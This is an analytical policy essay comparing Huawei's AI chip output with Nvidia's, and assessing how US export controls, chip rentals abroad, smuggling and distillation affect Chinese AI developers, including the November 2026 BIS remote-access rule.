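Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold over those two years, to roughly a million H100-equivalents a year, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million. Computing power per gigabyte in 2028 is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have. Reported figures range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. A larger memory would reduce Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte, and Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same memory supply.

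Nvidia's lead in performance comes largely from how densely TSMC can print transistors. SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than its current one. Huawei will therefore have to get most of its planned gains from larger dies or from more dies in each package, and both raise the risk that a defect ruins an expensive product.

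Huawei can also get more computing power from the same silicon by designing its chips for numbers with fewer bits. Somala and Bye report that this is partly how the roadmap it showed in September 2026 aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, up from fourfold in its earlier plans. Huawei also moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the company admitted at the same event that supply cannot keep up with demand. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be about four years behind through 2030, because launching a chip earlier does not increase the supply of memory.

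Epoch AI also modeled a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

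### Linking thousands of weaker chips

At its annual conference in September 2025, Huawei said that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing processes for a relatively long time, and that its strategy was to build larger systems out of the chips it could make. One such system is the CloudMatrix 384. SemiAnalysis estimates that each of its chips has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but it has five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, so the whole system is almost twice as powerful.

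Huawei planned to launch its next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips in the last quarter of 2026, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488 chips, a year later. Huawei says these will remain the most powerful machines of their kind for years. One Atlas 950 has the rated arithmetic speed of about 4,100 H100s, or of 23 Nvidia racks full of B300s.

How well 8,192 chips work together depends on the network. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can send 0.9 terabytes a second to any of the others, even when all of them are sending at once. Data moves between racks at about a ninth of that speed, so Nvidia's customers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one rack. In the CloudMatrix, each of the 384 chips can send 0.4 terabytes a second to any of the others, also when all of them are sending at once. The CloudMatrix is therefore better than Nvidia's system for jobs that need between 73 and 384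 chips to exchange data constantly.

Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips. It groups them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the machine. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip has to cross links that thousands of other chips share. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip. Epoch AI thinks this counts both directions, which would mean each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into the network. That rate is a poor guide to how much data reaches distant chips.

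Huawei has not published the machine's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other. If all 4,096 chips in one half sent data at full speed, the links between the halves would have to carry about 4,100 terabytes a second. If they can carry only an eighth of that, chips in different halves would communicate little faster than Nvidia's do between racks. Huawei has not published the speeds between particular pairs of chips either, so outsiders cannot work out how a large training run would perform.

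Some workloads would be affected less than this suggests. Expert parallelism, for example, mostly involves very short messages. Good software could also keep most of the traffic local. Reuters (2025) quotes Wang Shen, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who sees Huawei offsetting its weaker chips with its strength in networking and China's plentiful power. This is a sensible strategy, but Huawei's 320,000 or so 950DTs from 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. Huawei has also announced a "SuperCluster" of more than 500,000 chips, which would take about half of all the 950s it makes this year, including the 950PRs with slow memory.

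### LogicFolding and 2030

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of processing circuits on top of another. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area without any improvement in SMIC's process. Stacking also shortens some connections inside the chip, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

Huawei is trying LogicFolding on phones first. It reports that its folded 2026 Kirin processor has 54% more transistors per unit of area, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak speed. The last two gains don't occur together, because Huawei measured the power saving with the chip running more slowly. Huawei plans to release its first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, in 2030, and aims for a density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031.

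A phone processor is much easier to stack than an AI chip. It uses about 10 watts instead of several hundred, so it is easier to cool. It is also smaller, so it is less likely to have a defect, which matters because both dies in a stack have to work. In Epoch AI's illustration, 70% of phone dies are good, so about half of all two-die stacks would work. Only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies are good, so only one or two stacks in a hundred would work. Manufacturers can raise these rates by testing dies before joining them, but each failed stack would still waste a lot of silicon.

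China has some advantages in hybrid bonding, the method of joining copper contacts directly that LogicFolding relies on. Its companies have decades of experience in chip packaging, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. US export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. The Dutch firm Besi, a leading maker of them, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. This suggests that Chinese firms are preparing to use the method widely, though not necessarily for AI chips. The controls do cover some of the equipment needed to stack three or more layers, and Huawei would probably need that many to reach its 2031 target.

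Nvidia is likely to reach higher transistor densities before Huawei does. Its Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack circuits made with TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Epoch AI estimates that they will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for Huawei's Ascend chips of that time.

### What satellite images of Horinger show

Estimates of factory output are hard to check, but large data centres are visible in satellite images. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses such images to study Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China.

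Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its computers can draw. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on each roof. They left out the campus's northern zone, which has too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above one tower and blurred fan blades on others suggested that three of the four buildings were running, and Cottier and Bye expected the last to start by December.

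Because images cannot show which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

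Horinger is a partly independent check on the production estimates, because its power capacity comes from the images but its mix of chips comes from Epoch AI's own figures for Huawei's sales. By those figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold 11% or 12% of them, which is plausible for a flagship site. If Huawei had secretly made several times as many chips, they would have to be somewhere else. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is evidence against a much larger hidden site, but a large number of chips could still be spread across medium-sized buildings.

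### From Huawei to the whole of China

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much smaller than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2026 that leading American developers have about ten times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones.

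| What is compared | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026, all memory | About 26 to 1 |
| The same, with only Chinese HBM for Huawei | Nearly 200 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 to 1 |
| Leading developers, Institute for Progress | About 10 to 1 |
| The two countries, Parrack | About 9 to 1 |

These figures are compatible because the first two rows compare what two companies make in a year, while the last two compare what developers or countries can use. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they bought before the controls, smuggled in or rent abroad, and Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States. If China had to rely on its own factories from now on, the last two ratios would probably grow as its older Nvidia chips wore out.

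ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power from the number of chips it would need for the AI it trains and runs. The minimum is 558,000 H100-equivalents, including about 128,000 for training. If only a fifth of the country's capacity is in use at any time, the total rises to 2.8 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei alone had sold about 0.9 million by March 2026, which fits within this range and leaves room for Nvidia's chips. But the range is so wide that many other production estimates would fit too.

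The Institute for Progress's estimate is well below Epoch AI's. When Washington opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, the institute estimated that up to one million exported chips would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this implies a Chinese output of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. Much of the difference may come from how the two organizations count the 950PR, which Huawei had only just begun to make in volume, and chips with foreign memory.

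### How wrong the estimates could be

These studies share many inputs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI takes its figures for HBM production from SemiAnalysis, and the Horinger study uses Epoch AI's chip sales. A second ChinaTalk article, which counts chip supply, uses Epoch AI's method of converting chips to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI points out that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. But the match is weak confirmation, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

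Huawei's 2025 output is also uncertain. In September 2025, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That would mean about 300,000 in 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 610,000 by the end of that year, including some from late 2024. An error of a factor of two in either direction is therefore quite possible. Even doubling Huawei's output would bring it to less than 8% of Nvidia's.

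The choice of measure affects the result about as much. Huawei is closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can write answers. Epoch AI estimates that chips with Chinese HBM would have 1.4% of the total bandwidth of Nvidia's chips in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Applying the same method to all 1.5 million chips gives between 5% and 6% for 2026. Bandwidth may also cost about the same from either company. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT, with 4 terabytes a second, costs $20,000 and that a B300, with 8, costs $40,000. H100-equivalents therefore exaggerate Huawei's disadvantage in inference, although its less mature software adds to that disadvantage.

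China's abundant electricity helps Huawei run its less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Horinger's working buildings draw about 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, a small amount for a country of China's size. Cheap power would matter much more if Huawei could make ten times as many chips.

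Other Chinese chipmakers add less output than their number suggests. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Cambricon, like Huawei, is taking a growing share of the domestic market. But Cambricon needs the same scarce memory, so Huawei cannot use any stack that goes to Cambricon. In Epoch AI's model, counting all of CXMT's and XMC's HBM instead of only Huawei's share would raise Chinese output by about 30% in 2026 and nearly 50% in 2028, if the other firms' chips used the memory as well as Huawei's do. Those firms could add more by designing chips for slower memory, as Huawei did with the 950PR.

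A breakthrough in lithography would be more serious, because it would let SMIC print much denser chips. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Even if they arrived sooner and Huawei matched Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory by 2028, Nvidia would still have 11 times as much usable HBM, so Huawei's output would be about 9% of Nvidia's. To catch up, China would need the breakthrough, a far larger memory industry, and time to build factories for both. This could happen in the 2030s, especially if LogicFolding also works.

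### Huawei's postponed exports

Until recently, Huawei seemed ready to sell its AI chips abroad. In June 2026, its cloud chief for Latin America said the company was considering using Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei was also exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets, according to the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

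Chinese customers were already taking everything Huawei could make. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by late August. On 17 September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company would not expand fully into foreign markets for now because it lacked the capacity to meet demand at home. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, adds that Huawei was already talking with Chinese developers about large-scale training on the 950DT in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, presents the decision as a relief for Nvidia and AMD.

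Huawei's limited supply of chips weakens the argument that Chinese open models will soon spread the use of Chinese hardware abroad. A company in Jakarta can download DeepSeek's latest model today, and DeepSeek has published the software to run it on Huawei's Ascend chips. But Huawei has few chips to sell, so the company will most likely use Nvidia's. David Sacks has warned that a protected Huawei would become a competitor abroad. That may still happen, but the memory shortage has delayed it. Foreign buyers also have to consider the US government's May 2025 warning that using Ascend chips may breach US controls.

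Huawei could still make a few foreign sales for prestige or diplomacy, since Xu ruled out only a full expansion. Larger exports will depend on Chinese HBM. If Huawei uses it to make a million H100-equivalents in 2028 and exports a tenth of them, those 100,000 would fill roughly one data centre slightly larger than Horinger is now. Huawei might export more if Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips freely, because they would then need fewer of Huawei's. Nvidia's return to the Chinese market could therefore bring Huawei's chips to other countries sooner, which would weaken the case for those sales as a way to keep the world on American technology.

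## Whether export controls slow Chinese developers

Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet the best Chinese open models trail the American frontier by only a few months. A rough calculation shows how surprising that is. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American developers have about ten times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones. By McGuire's figures, the amount used in a frontier training run grows 4.2-fold a year. If capability depended on computing power alone, Chinese developers would be

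log(10) / log(4.2) ≈ 1.6 years

behind, or about 19 months. Most tests put the lag at between three and eight months. The calculation assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to their largest run, and a laboratory with few chips probably concentrates them more. Even so, Chinese developers seem to have made up for a good part of the shortage. They have done so by designing efficient models, using chips in other countries and distilling American models.

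### What China would have had without the controls

The effect on hardware is easier to estimate than the effect on models. China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the same share of that would be 4.6 to 5.8 million, or five to seven times Huawei's output. This probably overstates what China would have bought without the controls, because American demand has grown so much that China's share would have fallen anyway. But even the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario would be more than three times what Huawei will make this year.

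Nobody has a comparable estimate of how good Chinese models would have been without export controls. Researchers would normally compare China with a similar country that faced no controls, but there isn't one. The US government has also kept changing the rules, sometimes loosening them, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did in January for some chip sales to China. American laboratories have more money than Chinese ones, so they would own more chips even without controls. The Chinese government has also restricted imports of Nvidia's chips, although it might have been less interested in self-sufficiency if the US had never imposed controls.

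DeepSeek must have lost time when it tried and failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips. American export controls gave it a reason to try those chips, but Chinese authorities also encouraged it to use them, so the delay is hard to attribute to the controls alone.

There is more direct evidence of a shortage of computing power for serving users. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers within four days because demand exceeded its computing power. A company with easy access to chips could have rented more, although any company can run short after a popular launch. Moonshot lost paying customers, and therefore revenue, just when its model was attracting the most attention, and benchmark scores do not reflect that loss.

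### Getting more out of each chip

Most leading Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, so it needs about a twenty-seventh of the arithmetic of a model that used them all. DeepSeek V4 also saves arithmetic and memory on long texts. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. The company says a new design lets this model, built on one with about 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If so, GLM-5.4 needs roughly a third as much memory to store its parameters as those models do.

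These savings help a Chinese laboratory do more with the chips it has, but they do much less to close the gap with American laboratories. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so an American laboratory with ten times as many chips can adopt them and get the same proportional saving.

Developers everywhere have been cutting costs, too. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to a Stanford figure cited in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). American firms had strong commercial reasons to pursue such savings without any export controls, so it is hard to say how much of China's efficiency is a response to the controls.

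### Renting and smuggling foreign chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres legally. Smuggling chips into China without the required licence was already illegal. Either method gives Chinese developers computing power that export controls were meant to deny them, but renting is easier to trace because the chips stay in one place and the operator knows who is paying.

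The line between smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad is not always clear. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that denies helping to smuggle Nvidia chips into China, also rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are poor. In spring 2025, Heim put the estimates in the tens of thousands. The network that Gomes mentions smuggled at least $160 million worth, which would buy only about 5,000 to 6,000 H200s at $25,000 to $30,000 each. Subtracting Huawei's sales from China's needs does not narrow the range much either. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs computing power equal to between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100s, and Huawei had sold about 900,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. Foreign chips of every kind,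 including those that China bought legally, could therefore supply anywhere from almost none to nearly two million H100-equivalents.

There is better evidence about particular companies. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

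A cancelled contract gives some idea of how much one rental can matter. Moonshot recently gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to Yam News' *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026), which cites The Information. In late November, renting a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, cost $7.19 an hour. At that price, $150 million would pay for

$150 million / ($7.19 × 24) ≈ 870,000 chip-days

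Cunningham's model implies that the final training run for Kimi K3 would take about 250,000 chip-days on comparable chips, and that the whole programme, including experiments and post-training, would take at least five times as much. The Indonesian contract could have covered the final run three times over, or up to 70% of a programme like K3's. Large customers usually pay less than the market price, so it may have covered more. But Moonshot may have wanted some of the chips for serving users.

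### Distilling American models

Distillation also saves computing power by reducing the need for reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of inference. A laboratory can avoid much of that inference by training on answers from an American model that already reasons well. The model's developer has already paid for most of the experiments that produced those answers.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it suspected that nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models were part of distillation campaigns, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies involved. It tied more than 23 million of the exchanges to Moonshot (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning is especially useful for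 training because it shows how to reach an answer.

These exchanges would be a small part of a model's training text. At 5,000 tokens each, a generous estimate for ordinary conversations, 200 million exchanges would produce a trillion tokens. A model the size of Kimi K3 may train on 35 trillion, and Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would be about 0.3% of that. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pre-training, but it could be very useful in post-training, where a few hundred thousand good examples can change how a model behaves.

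How much K3 benefited from the answers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is disputed. Moonshot told Chinese media in July that K3's performance came from its own improvements to the underlying design. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in attributing it to their models' answers, since that would mean their rivals depend on them. They can count suspicious exchanges, but they cannot see what Moonshot did with the answers.

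Distillation might also help explain why the Chinese lag has stayed at a few months. A developer can only copy a model once it is available, and then needs time to collect its answers and train on them. This would keep a follower close behind without letting it take the lead. Better safeguards would lengthen the lag even if they prevented distillation of only the newest models.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

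The controls did not cover renting computing capacity because of how BIS defined an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. A licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad has been in force since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but it closed only part of the gap because those firms could still use chips owned by others. As recently as 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators they could keep using their chips until further notice.

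BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires anyone who exports advanced American AI chips, or passes them on abroad, to have a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is included. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. It is not an outright ban, because BIS will consider applications case by case.

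Its other main terms are:

- **Threshold.** The requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- **Changes of use.** A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips also needs a licence.
- **Existing services.** Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027, or they may lose access to future exports.
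- **Recommender systems.** Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for the systems that choose what to show their users.
- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s. KIberblick gives 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

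BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training or running advanced models on rented American chips, and the threshold is low enough to make training difficult. A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 95 days to pre-train DeepSeek V4-Flash and more than two years for a run the size of Kimi K3's. Plenty of useful work still fits under the threshold, including experiments, fine-tuning and serving a moderate number of users.

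The rule depends heavily on data-centre operators and suppliers to investigate who owns their customers. The exemption for recommender systems makes this harder, because operators must also know what customers do with the chips. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or requiring licences for more of their chip purchases.

The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, which could matter to operators who relied on the old guidance. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and the firm expects the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centres to be important issues. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The House had already passed a bill by Michael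 Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access.

### The first weeks under the rule

Companies reacted almost at once. Yam News, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Data centres in Asia started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Either a loss of Chinese customers or new supply could explain the drop.

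The effect on models is much less certain. On 26 November Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot. The Business Times, Constantin and Yam News all draw on that report, so they do not independently confirm it.

| | Zhipu | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Next flagship | GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters | Kimi K4 |
| Expected date before the rule | November 2026, later the end of the year | About January 2027, on its usual six-month cycle |
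| Sources' forecast | First quarter of 2027 or later | Around mid-2027, if it loses all overseas computing power |
| Computing power | Has partly opened its own data centre, with Chinese chips | Rents it, preferably from foreign suppliers |
| Reported effect of safeguards against distillation | Part of the reason for the delay | Slower work, and a switch to Google's and Meta's models |

The rule can hardly have caused Zhipu to miss its November date. It took effect more than halfway through the month and gave existing services another 90 days. To release a three-trillion-parameter model in November, Zhipu would have had to do most of the training before the rule took effect. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Large training runs also overrun for ordinary technical reasons, and a company may hold back a disappointing model.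 If American measures contributed to this delay, the only one that has happened so far, they were most likely the safeguards against distillation.

The delays that the sources attribute to the rule are forecasts. Moonshot's gap between major releases would stretch from six months to twelve or more only if the company lost all its overseas computing power. BIS could grant licences, and Moonshot has been trying to rent more chips in Europe. It also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training, although one source said that domestic supply could not make up the shortfall. Past releases give the forecast some basis. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July, so releasing K4 in mid-2027 would break the six-month pattern. That pattern excludes smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November.

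The sources may have reasons to stress the damage. Someone close to a Chinese lab might want to persuade Beijing to provide more domestic chips, or to prepare investors for a late release. Zhipu and Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the American government and American labs as clamping down at the same time. The effects of the two are therefore hard to separate, and they may reinforce each other. A lab that can no longer get good answers from Claude has to generate more of its own, which takes more computing power when computing power is also becoming harder to rent. Removing either obstacle might therefore offset much of the other.

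Comparing laboratories would help separate the effect of the rule on renting computing power abroad from that of the safeguards against distillation. All the laboratories face the safeguards, but they rent different amounts of computing power abroad. DeepSeek has thousands of Huawei chips, Zhipu has its own data centre, and Moonshot depends on rentals. If Moonshot falls behind in 2027 while the other two keep to their schedules, the rental rule is a likely cause. If all three slow down by about the same amount, the safeguards are the better explanation. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and DeepSeek may also have been renting Nvidia chips abroad.

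### Whether the controls encouraged efficiency and openness

Critics argue that the controls made China's AI industry more efficient and more open, and therefore stronger. Jin and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence for the first part of this claim. They combined Chinese policy documents, open model releases, scientific papers and patents with activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code.

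On GitHub they counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a project so that they can change it. They compared projects related to language models and associated with China with similar projects associated with the United States, in the weeks around major American policy events. Forks of the Chinese projects rose by 0.143 per project per week and forks of the American ones by 0.012. The difference is

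0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

forks per project per week, or about one extra fork every seven or eight weeks for each project. The divergence was greatest around controls that directly restricted advanced chips. After the first of these, in October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards subjects such as compressing models, running them more cheaply and fine-tuning only a small part of their parameters.

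Subtracting the American figure is sensible because it removes much of the effect of a worldwide rush to try a new model, which raises forks in both countries. But it works only if Chinese and American activity would have changed by the same amount without the policy events, which is doubtful. The October 2022 controls came less than two months before ChatGPT, and the Biden administration issued its diffusion rule in the week before DeepSeek released R1. Chinese programmers might well have responded more strongly than American ones to R1, a Chinese model, regardless of US policy that month.

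China also supported open source before it was short of chips. Jin and colleagues trace the policy to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, and note that both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls. In 2023 the French company Mistral also published weights and adopted a mixture-of-experts design. It had much less money and computing power than the leading American laboratories, but France faced no chip controls. Having fewer chips than one's rivals may be enough to make both choices attractive, whatever the cause.

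Jin and colleagues write only that the controls are "associated with" a more open system, and that the pattern is consistent with a response to the controls. They also offer a plausible explanation, which is that a developer that may lose access to foreign chips or closed models has more reason to value a model it can run and alter on its own machines. Huawei had already done something similar with phones. After it lost access to parts of Google's Android, it backed OpenHarmony, an open operating system that other Chinese companies could build on.

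Even if the controls caused the shift, they backfired only if China gained more from efficiency and openness than it lost in computing power. Forks measure interest in a project rather than the quality of a model, so they cannot show this. Jin and colleagues find that the best fine-tuned versions of open models often match or beat the originals on standard tests, but this is partly because they pick the best of many versions, some of which developers may have tuned for those tests. The advantage is also smallest for large models, which most need scarce chips.

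The shift towards efficiency research is equally consistent with the controls having slowed Chinese developers. Engineers work hardest at saving whatever they are short of, so a rush of papers on compressing models suggests that the controls were having an effect. Chinese laboratories could have become better at using the chips they had while still progressing more slowly than they would have with more. The controls probably encouraged some of this work, but there is little evidence that it left China ahead of where it would have been without them.

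### How long a chip shortage takes to show

Another explanation for the good Chinese models of recent years is that the controls have not had time to work. Companies use AI chips for several years, so after a ban on new sales they can keep running the chips they have, and at first they lose only the additional chips they would have bought.

If a laboratory could train a frontier model on the day of a ban but never acquired another chip, it would fall behind as frontier training runs grew 4.2-fold a year. Its largest run would be about half the size of the leaders' after six months, a quarter after one year and less than 6% after two. Efficient design could offset much of the gap in the first year, but probably not in the third.

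DeepSeek's history fits this account. In December 2024 it released V3, the model that persuaded many people that the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules and which Washington restricted in October 2023. Chinese firms have kept finding other supplies since that restriction. Nvidia could sell them the H20 until April 2025, and Huawei made hundreds of thousands of chips with foreign memory that it had stockpiled before the restrictions of December 2024.

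Supporters of the controls can use this argument to explain away almost any result, because they can always say that a good Chinese model came from old chips. To be testable, the argument needs a date by which the controls should show an effect. Huawei will have used up most of its stockpiled memory by the end of 2026, and rented Nvidia chips are now harder to get. If a lack of chips holds back Chinese developers, their lag should start to grow in 2027 and be obvious by 2028. A lag of three months in 2028 would be strong evidence that the shortage affected the best models less than supporters expected.

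A restriction on renting should affect developers sooner than a ban on sales, because a company that rents its chips has no old ones to fall back on. Moonshot could lose much of its computing power in February 2027, when the 90 days run out, if the operators it rents from do not obtain licences. The model after Kimi K4 will be a better test of this than K4, because it will be the first that Moonshot has to develop entirely under the new rule. Some of the work on K4 will have been done before the deadline.

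## What control over chips can achieve after weights are published

Even if the November 2026 rule delays Kimi K4, it cannot undo the release of Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Chip controls can still influence how widely people use a published model and how soon a better one follows. Compute governance has four main aims, and published weights and Chinese chips affect each differently.

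| Aim | Effect of published weights | Effect of Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a capability | The delay ends for everyone on the day of release | Delays get shorter as Huawei makes more chips |
| Limiting the scale of its use | Little, because every user still needs chips | The United States can limit only those who depend on American chips |
| Seeing who develops what | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can see who adapts it | American sales records and cloud rules miss part of the field |
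| Verifying agreements | Limits on small-scale use become impossible to check | Checks built into chips need Beijing's consent |

Publication undermines the first aim most, because a delay ends once one laboratory publishes. Until then, while the best open models are Chinese, slowing Moonshot or Zhipu also delays everyone waiting for their weights, whether a hospital or a criminal gang. American developers limit this effect. Amazon's Ergo is only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so even a much longer setback in China would delay users of open models by only about three months, if Amazon kept up its pace and kept publishing.

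### Eleven chips to run a model, tens of thousands to train it

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up four bits, or half a byte, the whole model takes up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The weights would just fit on eleven chips with 128 gigabytes of memory each, such as Huawei's 910C. That would leave only 8 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, so a practical system would need more chips, perhaps sixteen in two servers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot itself recommends at least 64. Training takes thousands of times as many chips as holding one copy in memory. Cunningham estimated that training a model like K3 would take about 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs for seven weeks.

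Sixteen chips are too few for export controls to catch. They would fit in a van, and the November rule on overseas data centres applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s, roughly sixty times the computing power of those sixteen chips.

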